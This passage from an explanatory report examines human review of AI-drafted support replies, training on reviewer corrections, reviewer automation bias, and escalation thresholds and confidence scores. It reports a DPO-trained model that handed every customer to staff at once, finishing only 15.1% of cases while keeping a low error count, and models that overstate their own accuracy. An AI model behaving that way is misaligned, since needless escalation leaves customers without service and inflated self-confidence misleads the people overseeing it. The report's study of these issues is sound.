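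After SFT, the model kept calling its software tools without stopping, and the team abandoned it after one test case. After DPO, it passed customers to human staff in its first turn and completed only 15.1% of simulated cases, down from 95.2% before training. Its rate of confirmed errors was only 1.88%, because it handed conversations over so early that it had few chances to make a mistake.

The third method, *self-distillation*, kept 94.1% of cases successful and cut the error rate from 4.11% to 1.97%. The model writes a new reply at the point where it went wrong. A frozen copy of the model reads that reply along with an explanation of the error and a corrected version. Training then moves the model's word probabilities towards the copy's. Most words are just as likely with or without the explanation, so training mainly changes the decision that was wrong.

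Jiang and colleagues blame the two failures on the small amount of data, since SFT had worked in their first round of training with about fifty times as many examples. T-Tech likewise had tens of thousands of corrections and mixed them with old logs. A company with only a few hundred corrections would be safer saving them until it has more, or using them in the ways described below that don't change the model's weights.

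Their rules for writing corrections also apply to human edits. A correction may use only facts the model had at the time. If the order system showed "not picked up" and the model told the customer the kitchen was still preparing the food, the correction may remove that claim but not add a status that arrived later. Each correction also stays attached to the policy that applied that day. The shop could therefore keep corrections made under its old 30-day return policy, as long as the training input includes that policy.

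### Airbnb's preferences and adoptions

Airbnb's workers had compared two drafts in each case and recorded whether they would use the one they preferred. Zhao and colleagues used these labels to train the writing model with odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains a model to imitate the preferred reply and penalizes the rejected one. They tested whether knowing which draft a worker preferred was enough.

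| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Clear preferences | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Clear preferences, adopted replies only | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Language models scored the replies for helpfulness and agreed with Airbnb's experts about 80% of the time. Citation overlap is the number of sources that both the model and a person cited, divided by the number that either of them cited. Training on preferences alone made replies more helpful but their citations worse. When the team kept only drafts that workers would also use, citations became better than the baseline, but the gain in helpfulness shrank by about two-thirds. A plausible reason is that a worker can prefer the clearer of two drafts even when it relies on the wrong document, but is less likely to send it.

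In the main comparison, the share of correct responses rose from 0.851 to 0.882 with labels from live work, and to 0.868 with labels from the older offline process. Airbnb also used workers' ratings of sources to train its search, so the comparison covers changes to both search and the writing model. The share of relevant documents among the top eight search results rose from 0.357 to 0.410.

Old data remained useful, as it did at T-Tech. Retraining on a mix of old and new labels gave better search results than retraining on new labels alone, even for recent cases.

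Corrections add less when the model is already good. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of workers' edits on Airbnb's internal case notes, and the overall score rose only from 0.879 to 0.885. Most of the gain came from more complete notes, since the truthfulness score was already 0.995.

### Why the model's own mistakes are useful

T-Tech's results suggest that corrections help more than logged steps. When the training data included 40,000 corrections, adding 70,000 logged steps made almost no difference on rejected cases (25.74% against 25.72%). When the data included 100,000 logged steps, adding 20,000 corrections added 4 points. The test favours corrections because it consists of the same kind of cases, but there is also a more general reason to expect corrections to help more.

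Old logs record what skilled workers do in the situations they get into. Skilled workers rarely open the wrong procedure, so the logs contain few examples of how to recover from that mistake. A model trained on them may open the wrong procedure and reach a screen unlike anything in its training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use *covariate shift*.

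The damage grows with the length of the task. Suppose a model makes a mistake at 1% of steps and, after its first mistake, gets every later step wrong too. It will average about 2 wrong steps in a 20-step session and about 7 in a 40-step session. If it could recover after each mistake, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the worst case, errors grow with the square of the number of steps.

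Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Their method, *DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation"), has four steps:

1. Train a model on examples from an expert.
2. Let the model act, with the expert taking some of the turns at first.
3. Ask the expert what to do in every situation that comes up, including those that the model's mistakes created.
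4. Add the answers to the earlier examples, retrain on everything, and repeat.

If $D_i$ is the training set after round $i$, the next one is

$$D_{i+1}=D_i\cup\{(s,a_e)\},$$

where $s$ stands for the situations reached in that round and $a_e$ for the expert's action in each. Under the method's assumptions, errors then grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. Li and colleagues applied it to AI agents that repair software, with a larger model as the expert, and solved 3.6 to 3.9 percentage points more test problems than with the best alternative they tried.

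Draft-and-approve produces much of this data as a by-product. The model proposes a step in a situation that it helped to create, and the worker accepts it or shows what to do instead. Borovkov and colleagues call their process "DAgger-like", but DAgger needs an expert's answer at every step, while T-Tech's workers review only critical actions. If the model opens the wrong procedure and nobody reviews that step, the log may contain a correction to the message that followed but not to the step that caused the problem.

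A worker who rejects a proposal also usually continues the task for several steps. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) studies this kind of training data, in which an expert takes over partway through the model's attempt and finishes the task. A model can learn from such data how to recover from its mistakes, but after the takeover the data again contain only situations that the expert reached, so DAgger's mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

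At Keeta, training on past conversations raised the share of simulated cases that the model completed from 79% to 93%. But its rate of confirmed errors also rose, from 5.59% to 6.42%, and customers were less satisfied with it than with GPT-5.4, the model it was meant to replace. After five rounds of training on its own failures, the model had an error rate of 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, and customers were about equally satisfied with the two. Other software around the model also changed during the weeks of this training, and there was no comparison with a model trained on more past conversations instead, so the training on failures may not account for all of the improvement.

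### Learning without retraining

Training takes time, and a worker who corrects the same phrase every day would like the drafts to change by the next day. A company can change them that quickly by changing the model's input instead of its weights.

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues developed an early version of this idea in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. After each substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points" or "informal". The system stores this description with a numerical summary of the request. When a new request arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the model's prompt.

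In a test with 200 emails and GPT-4 as the simulated user, the best version cut total editing by 73%. It cut editing of summaries by 31%. Putting old drafts and their edits directly into the prompt hardly helped with emails. Using a single description for every kind of document made summaries worse than they were with no learning, because the user wanted different styles for different sources. The shop would have the same problem if it learned a cheerful tone from delivery questions and used it to refuse refunds.

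The descriptions are in plain language, so people can read and correct them, which they can't do with a model's weights. This matters because a faulty correction also takes effect at once. In Airbnb's note-taking system, each edited note becomes part of the prompt for later notes on the same case, so a wrong date that a worker typed by accident would carry forward too.

Training on corrections works better for preferences about tone than for facts. If workers keep replacing "30 days" with "14 days", the shop should check the returns article the model reads. Correcting the article fixes every reply that depends on it, including replies to questions very different from those that led to the edits.

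At Keeta, a confirmed error leads to training only if the model was at fault. A faulty policy goes back to whoever maintains it, and engineers repair broken tools. Where possible, the team finds the cause by rerunning the conversation and changing the model, the policy or the tool one at a time. Training the model on every error could teach it to work around a broken refund tool, which would be a new error once the tool was repaired.

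### Test cases and OpenAI's sales assistant

The shop could also use a correction as a test, by saving the headphones conversation and checking before each new release that the refund goes to the gift card. If the model was trained on the same conversation, it may pass because it memorized the answer, so the shop needs to keep its test cases out of the training data. Keeta does this by building its tests from current policies instead of from the failures it trains on. One score is not enough to judge a model, since the DPO model that handed over every customer had fewer confirmed errors than the model Keeta deployed.

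*Converting inbound leads into customers at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an assistant that answers companies asking about OpenAI's products. During training, every draft went to sales staff for correction, and their corrections became training data. OpenAI reports that accuracy rose from 60% to more than 98% "within weeks".

OpenAI does not define accuracy, which could mean that the facts were right, that a salesperson left the draft unchanged, or that the draft passed an automated test. The article also omits how many emails were graded, who graded them, and whether the final score came from new questions or ones that staff had already corrected. An employee quoted in the article gives the 98% figure only for "first emails", and a first answer to a product question is probably easier than the fifth message in a negotiation.

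The cause of the improvement is uncertain too. The article credits the corrections, but the employee credits the automated tests, which let a team of two engineers check changes quickly. The article also doesn't say whether "training data" means OpenAI changed the model's weights, so some of the improvement may have come from better prompts or documents.

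## How reviewers use drafts and which errors they miss

Every correction in a training set depends on a worker noticing an error. If she misses the wrong refund destination in the headphones draft, the customer receives the incorrect message and the log records an approval. How often this happens depends on how people use drafts, but research on that has mostly measured speed and satisfaction.

### Support workers with AI suggestions

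In early 2024, Alibaba gave a random half of 5,940 Taobao support workers, all with less than a year in the job, access to the assistant that suggests a diagnosis and a solution. Ni and colleagues found that over four weeks, access cut the time workers took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and the length of the chat by 1.1%. Average ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. They attribute this to Alibaba's rules: the assistant helped workers diagnose problems and communicate, but it gave them no new solutions to offer.

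The averages are small partly because workers used a suggestion in only 21.5% of chats. They sent it unedited in about four-fifths of those chats. Unedited use grew steadily during the experiment, while edited use stayed about level.

The effects also varied with how well customers had rated each worker beforehand.

| Workers, by earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|
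| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | no clear change |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | −0.28 |

The best-rated workers got worse ratings with the assistant, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem. These workers used suggestions about half as often as the lowest-rated workers, so relying heavily on bad suggestions probably didn't cause the decline. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted their routine. The best-rated workers answered more slowly later in the conversation and spent more time in other customers' chats, although the evidence for the extra time in other chats is statistically weak.

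Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long experiment with 138 support workers and more than 250,000 conversations. According to the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the company gave workers access to the AI suggestions on many dates, so the researchers could compare workers who had them with those still waiting. Workers with suggestions replied 22% faster, sent more messages and wrote replies that a language model rated as more empathetic. For a brand-new worker, the estimated cut in response time was about 70%.

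Customers with repeat complaints hardly became happier, because no suggestion could fix a recurring delivery problem. A very quick human reply could even backfire when a chatbot had already failed a customer, because she suspected that she was still talking to the bot.

*Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2025) found that, at a meal-delivery company, AI improved the mood of workers who handled only chats but worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels.

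Ratings and response times are poor measures of accuracy. A customer who receives a prompt, friendly reply with the wrong refund deadline may give it five stars and not discover the mistake until after the three days in which Alibaba counts repeat contacts.

### Drafts in hospital inboxes

Much of the other evidence comes from hospitals, where patients write to their doctors through an online portal and a model drafts the reply. A health system in New York logged how 75 staff used such drafts over ten months. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that staff started from the draft 19.4% of the time when they saw one. Replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for those written from scratch.

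Those 24 seconds may not be a saving, because staff chose when to use a draft and may have picked the easier messages. They also spent time reading drafts they didn't use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) also reports that the system drafted an answer to every message, although 80% of messages received no response. Use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital improved the model's instructions, and staff preferred short, informative drafts.

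Other hospitals had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists live systems in which staff used 12% to 20% of drafts, though use later reached 36% in one of them. Staff in that system sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In another system, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and did not spend less time replying.

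A Dartmouth study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tried to predict how much editing AI drafts would need. The tests used 700 messages, and about 144,000 of the 146,000 portal conversations cited in news coverage were used for training. A judging model compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently, and counted what the clinician would have to add and delete.

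The best commercial model's drafts contained 43% of what the clinician had written, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinician's reply. The researchers combined the two figures into a single score, which they interpreted as a 26% reduction in editing. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the reduction was 24%. By this measure, the model's drafts were about as useful as a colleague's replies, though neither was very useful.

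The measure probably overstates how much clinicians would edit. It assumes they would turn every draft into the reply they would have written themselves, but busy people often accept a reply that differs from their own. It also counts deleting a sentence as the same effort as writing one. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) notes that the researchers have yet to measure editing time, so the claim that drafts slow doctors down remains a prediction.

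In the study, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. Patient Care Online describes a 32-year-old woman on acid-reflux medication who wrote about persistent nausea. The draft suggested changes to her diet, but her doctor asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer could find every sentence in that draft reasonable and still miss that it should have asked about pregnancy.

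### Twenty doctors and four wrong drafts

Joshua Biro and colleagues measured how often doctors catch such errors in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor reviewed drafts for 18 fictitious patient messages, editing them where necessary before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

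- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One did not recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, about two-thirds of the wrong drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

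Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each wrong draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have changed something else and left the error in place. An edit in the log therefore doesn't show that the reviewer found the mistake.

The experiment had only 20 participants and four wrong drafts. The patients were invented, so the doctors may have taken less care than usual. Every doctor worked from drafts, so the experiment didn't measure how often they would have made the same mistakes without drafts. On the other hand, 22% of the drafts were wrong. If a company's drafting system is wrong 2% or 5% of the time, its reviewers have less reason to stay alert.

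Two of the errors have close equivalents in commercial support. Outdated vaccination advice resembles an old returns policy, and a misspelled medicine resembles a wrong order number. In both cases the reviewer can check the draft against a document or record. The two missed diagnoses required medical judgment, and most questions about parcels require nothing similar. Still, a customer could ask the shop for a refund and mention in passing that the headphones became hot enough to burn her ear. A draft that dealt only with the refund would leave out the urgent part, much as the diagnoses were missed.

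Working conditions also differ between hospitals and Taobao. Hospital staff can ignore a draft and write their own reply, and they usually do. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, staff edited nearly all the drafts they used. Taobao's workers took about six to eight seconds to decide on a suggestion, and they usually sent the ones they used unchanged. But those suggestions were only two lines long, and Alibaba's procedures limited what the right answer could be.

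Taobao also provides some evidence on how well support workers filter suggestions. Workers there record the customer's problem at the end of each chat, and Ni and colleagues compared this record with the problem each AI suggestion appeared to address. Workers used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched and 19.1% of those that did not. The comparison relies on keywords and counts some vague suggestions as mismatches, so it is a poor substitute for checking whether each suggestion was wrong. But the gap should have been wider if workers had been rejecting most of the bad suggestions.

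### Why people accept wrong suggestions

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of mistake that automation bias leads to. A person may follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a worker approves a refund to the Mastercard even though her screen shows the gift-card payment. Or she may fail to act because the system did not prompt her to, as with the hot headphones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons: people overlook the signs of an error, or they believe the system's judgment is better than their own.

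The effect can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

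The radiologists deferred to the suggestions even though 30% of the later ones were wrong, so the rarity of errors can't be the whole explanation. They also had no quick way to confirm a rating, because ratings depend on judgment. A support worker can open the payment record, which should make errors easier to catch in support work if the worker does open it.

Whether a reviewer corrects a wrong draft depends partly on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Zendesk's assistant makes correction harder in this way because it doesn't let workers edit a suggested refund.

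Attention can also fall after a long run of correct drafts. Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened in their study, since 14 of the 18 drafts contained no error. They also mention burnout and the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. The experiment was not designed to separate these causes.

Checking less as drafts improve can be a sensible choice, however. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models it as a search. Suppose a draft contains an error that takes $k$ minutes to find on average. If the reviewer looks for $t$ minutes, the chance that she misses it is

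$$\exp(-t/k).$$

Let $e$ again be the share of wrong drafts. An error costs $R$ minutes to repair if she finds it and $L$ minutes of later work if she does not. To minimise the total time, including the later work, she should check for

$$t = k\,\ln\!\left(\frac{e}{e_0}\right), \qquad e_0=\frac{k}{L-R},$$

and she should not check at all if $e$ is below $e_0$. With this amount of checking, her chance of missing an error is $e_0/e$. The share of all replies that go out wrong is $e$ times that chance, which is simply $e_0$. It does not depend on how good the drafts are.

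Suppose an error at the shop takes half a minute to find, one minute to repair and 51 minutes to sort out later. Then $e_0$ is 1%.

| Drafts that are wrong | What the reviewer believes | Checking time | Catch rate | Wrong replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 48 seconds | 80% | 10 |
| 2% | 2% | 21 seconds | 50% | 10 |
| 5% | 2% | 21 seconds | 50% | 25 |

When the drafts improve from 5% wrong to 2% wrong, the reviewer saves 27 seconds per draft, but customers receive as many wrong replies as before. In the last row, she trusts the system too much. She works just as fast as in the second row but sends two and a half times as many errors. A manager who looks only at speed could not tell these two cases apart.

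In the model, the reviewer cares about the 51 minutes, but at many companies a colleague deals with the complaint, while the reviewer's own targets reward speed. She would then check less than the recommended amount. The exact result also depends on the assumed search pattern, though Lijo proves that too much trust never increases checking under any pattern.

Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers, which compared draft briefs with companies' financial filings. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewing model let no wrong figures through. When they gave a rate ten times lower, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. This result gives the mechanism some support, but human reviewers may respond differently.

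### Missing information

The doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They were bad at catching both. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written medical notes, argues that reviewers can be expected to miss omissions most often because there is no wrong sentence to notice. Biro's results do not clearly support this, but four drafts are too few to reveal a modest difference.

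The difference is much clearer when a language model does the checking. Fox and colleagues took accurate medical notes and made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or altering a fact. They asked models to score both versions against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight designs, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of cases when it contained added or altered content. For omissions the range was 50% to 63%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A company that adds a second model to support its reviewers would therefore get the least help with omissions.

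### Catch rate and acceptance rate

Suppose the shop's system writes 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers change a draft only when they find an error in it. The log then records an acceptance rate of

$$1-e\,c,$$

where $c$ is the catch rate, while the share of replies that go out wrong is

$$e\,(1-c).$$

| Catch rate | Errors corrected | Wrong replies sent | Acceptance rate in the log |
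|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0 | 95.0% |
| 60% | 30 | 20 | 97.0% |
| 33% (about the level in Biro's study) | 17 | 33 | 98.3% |
| 20% | 10 | 40 | 99.0% |
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 100.0% |

The acceptance rate is highest when reviewers approve every draft, including the wrong ones. If the share of wrong drafts they catch falls from 60% to 20%, the number of wrong replies sent doubles, but the acceptance rate rises from 97% to 99%.

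A rising acceptance rate can also mean that the drafts have improved. If reviewers still caught 60% of the errors, the acceptance rate would be 99% when only about 17 drafts in 1,000 were wrong. Reviewers would correct 10 of those and send 7. A 99% acceptance rate can therefore mean that either 7 or 40 wrong replies were sent, and the difference matters if the company uses acceptance rates to justify autonomy.

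Edits for taste distort real logs further. If the shop discourages them, its acceptance rate will rise with no change in accuracy.

Missed errors also affect training. If reviewers caught 20% of the errors, the shop would collect ten corrections and 40 wrong replies logged as approved. A model trained to imitate the approved replies would have four times as many examples of the mistakes as of their corrections.

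The shop needs information from outside the approval log to separate the two explanations, so it could have a second person reread some of the approved replies. If she missed no errors, she would find about 6 in 300 replies if the catch rate were 60% and about 12 if it were 20%. Random variation could easily obscure a difference that small, so the shop would need a larger sample or several rounds.

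### Remedies for inattentive review

The shop could measure the catch rate more directly with *planted errors*, by inserting known mistakes into some drafts and recording whether reviewers correct them. Software would block any draft approved with a planted mistake still in it. If reviewers caught 20 out of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 40%, with a plausible range of about 28% to 54%. The estimate holds for real errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to spot. Planting only misspelled names, for example, would not help much in estimating how often reviewers miss an outdated policy.

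It is less certain that planted errors make people more careful. Biro and colleagues planted errors to test doctors once, not to keep them alert over months. Some indirect evidence suggests that reviewers do better when they encounter errors often. *For the record* cites research on notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. People who work with such notes quickly learn that they need correcting. But a garbled word is also easier to notice than a fluent sentence with the wrong date, so the frequency of errors may not be why review worked well. Planted errors might also teach reviewers to look for the kinds of mistakes the company plants.

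Having workers decide before they see the draft has better support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to make their own decision first. At the shop, a worker could select the refund destination from the order record before the draft appears, and software could then compare her choice with the draft. She would have to check the payment history in every case, which removes much of the time saving, so this method makes more sense for refunds than for delivery questions. It wouldn't help a worker who has misunderstood the policy.

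In a related method, the model argues for both possible answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for each answer. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In support work, most drafts are right, so even a small loss of accuracy on those could outweigh the gain on the wrong ones.

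Their second study suggests that telling people to look things up may not be enough to catch errors. Participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. However, they were not experts and had to judge whatever they found on the web, whereas a support worker can check the order record, which is much more reliable.

Marking doubtful passages could direct a reviewer to the sentence most likely to be wrong. None of the studies above tested this on people who approve messages, and research on explanations is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the reasons for an AI recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations help when checking the answer is easy compared with working it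 out alone. If so, placing the payment record next to the word "Mastercard" should help reviewers more than only labeling the sentence as uncertain.

Highlighting parts of a draft for review also carries a risk, because people tend to overlook problems that an automated system has not flagged. If the software highlights the delivery date, a reviewer may check the date and skim the rest. The software also can't highlight information that is missing from the draft.

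Fox and colleagues found a partial solution for omissions. They had a model list the facts in the conversation and check whether each one appeared in the note, rather than asking it whether anything was missing. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both missed most of the notes with omissions, but the first version also named the missing fact, so a person could confirm it quickly. The shop could show reviewers a similar list of what the customer had mentioned, so that "Headphones became hot" would appear beside a draft that is only about a refund.

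*Easier checking* deserves more attention than it usually gets, given how strongly effort affected corrections in the annotation experiment. In Lijo's model, if the shop displayed the relevant order record and policy beside each draft, and this halved the time to find an error to 15 seconds, the best checking time when 5% of drafts are wrong would fall from 48 to 35 seconds. Wrong replies would fall from 10 to 5 per 1,000. This is a prediction, not a measurement, but easier checking is the only remedy here that could make review both faster and more accurate. Letting workers correct a refund amount directly would remove another reason to approve a wrong one.

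*Lighter workloads* may help, since Recchia and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that mental load makes automation bias worse. In a survey of 834 workers five months after the Taobao experiment, 66.9% said they tended to follow the assistant during busy periods, and 8.8% said they did when work was light. The experiment's logs, however, show that workers used suggestions less often when they had more chats open. Neither result shows how workload affects the catch rate, because a worker can follow a suggestion after checking it properly.

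More time per draft is also expensive. If the shop doubled review time from 30 to 60 seconds, its 10,000 weekly messages would take another 83 hours, or about $2,000 at $24 an hour. Suppose 5% of the drafts are wrong and the extra time raised the catch rate from 20% to 60%. Reviewers would then stop 200 more wrong replies a week, at $10 each. That would be cheap for preventing a misdirected refund but poor value for most mistakes in delivery updates. Reviewers could spend 60 seconds per draft without the shop hiring anyone if they read half as many, but the shop would first need a way to tell which drafts they could skip.

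## Choosing which individual replies need a person

For each draft, the shop's system can either act, by sending the reply and issuing any refund, or escalate the case to a support worker. Acting has almost no downside if the draft is right and a large one if it is wrong. Escalating takes the worker's time either way. The better choice therefore depends on how likely the draft is to be right.

### The break-even probability

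Let $p$ be the probability that the draft is right, $L$ again the loss from a wrong reply, and $h$ the cost of handing the case to a person. Acting costs $(1-p)L$ on average, so the system should act only if

$$(1-p)L \le h, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \ge 1-\frac{h}{L}.$$

Suppose a worker needs seven and a half minutes to read the conversation and answer it, which costs $3 at $24 an hour, and a wrong reply costs $60. The threshold for sending a draft without review is then $1-3/60$, or 95%. A draft with a 98% chance of being right has an expected loss of $1.20, so the system should send it. At 90%, the expected loss is $6, more than the $3 cost of a worker's reply, so a person should handle it. If a 30-second check costing 20 cents were enough, the threshold would rise to 99.7%, and more drafts would go to a worker.

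The formula assumes that the person always gets the answer right. If she catches only a fraction $c$ of the errors, the threshold becomes $1-h/(cL)$, so catching half of them lowers it from 95% to 90%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, accounts for reviewers' errors when choosing the threshold and limits the share of cases sent to reviewers to what they have time for. Under the paper's rule, a system does not qualify to run unattended if no threshold satisfies every limit. A shop whose workers can read 2,000 messages a week, but whose threshold sends them 4,000, should not simply lower the threshold until they can keep up.

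The system has to estimate $p$. If its estimates are 5 points too high, it sends drafts with as little as a 90% chance of being right, where the expected loss is twice the price of asking a person. If they are 4 points too low, it escalates a draft with a 98% chance of being right and spends $3 to avoid an expected loss of $1.20. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the 95% rule in its general form and proves that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost. Overestimating is more dangerous because a wrong reply loses $60, while an unnecessary review wastes at most $3.

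### Eight models, eight thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured when language models escalate if nobody gives them a threshold. They used records of human decisions: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers called a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A model first predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or leave the case to a person. Most prompts included a hint about accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had received a loan.

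The researchers compared hints with different accuracy figures to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Among the Qwen models, the larger one had the higher threshold, 81% versus 56%. For two other models the estimate exceeded 100%, so the fitted line predicted that they would escalate more than half of their cases even at perfect accuracy.

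None of these thresholds was wrong in itself, since the prompts did not specify how serious an error would be. But a shop that switched to another model from the same company could see its escalations double or nearly disappear, even if its instructions stayed the same.

The researchers then removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to calculate its implied estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was higher than the model's actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). On average, GPT-5-mini's estimate was close to its actual accuracy (80% versus 78%), but it was up to 38 points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some toxic comments.

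Next, the researchers told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The table shows how often each model made the lower-cost choice.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

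Stating the cost barely helped the Qwen model until it could also reason at length before deciding. Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained the model on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film ratings, which were not in the training data.

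This result is of limited use to a support team because the hint supplied the accuracy figure. Without the hint, the fine-tuned model generated a made-up figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Its share of correct choices fell to about 84% across all cost ratios, and to between 48% and 68% when errors cost four times as much as escalation. The model had learned the threshold arithmetic, which ordinary software can already do. A customer's email doesn't include an accuracy figure for replies of that kind, so the shop still has to get $p$ from another source. A reply can also go wrong in more ways than a yes-or-no prediction.

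### Four sources of a confidence score

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were more confident in their own answers than in the same answers from a user, largely regardless of whether the answers were right. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was near zero when they came from the user and as high as 60% when they came from the model. The shop might get a more sceptical rating if it showed the model its draft as somebody else's work.

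Many models also output the probability they gave each word fragment. A low probability for "Mastercard" could mean the model guessed. But an email has many acceptable wordings, so a low average across the email may only mean that the model had other ways to phrase it. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found that a right answer outscored a wrong one 80% of the time when they averaged the probabilities over the short answer alone, and 64% of the time when they averaged over everything the model had written. Random scores would give 50%.

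Another approach is to generate the answer several times and count how often the versions agree. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* with models that marked students' science answers. All five attempts agreed in 89.5% of cases, but the models marked only about three-quarters of the answers correctly. Repetition can expose random errors, but if a returns article is outdated, all five drafts will give the old deadline.

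Finally, the shop can train a critic on drafts that people have graded. Alves and Vermeersch compared this with most of the cheaper methods on 10,705 questions, nearly all of which asked for a fact from a given passage. The model answered 81% of them correctly. For each kind of score, the table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the *coverage*, here the share of answers the system could release while keeping those answers accurate enough.

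| Source of the score | Calibration error | Coverage at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained scorer that reads the model's internal state | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Trained scorer that reads only text (best at 95%) | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Word-fragment probabilities | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| The same model, asked to judge the answer separately | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
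| The model's own statement | 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model's confidence ratings of its own answers had one of the lowest calibration errors but were useless for automation. Calibration only requires confidence to match accuracy within each group of answers that share a score. If 81% of all answers are right, a model that reports 81% every time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The model's ratings came close to this, with only eight different values across all the questions.

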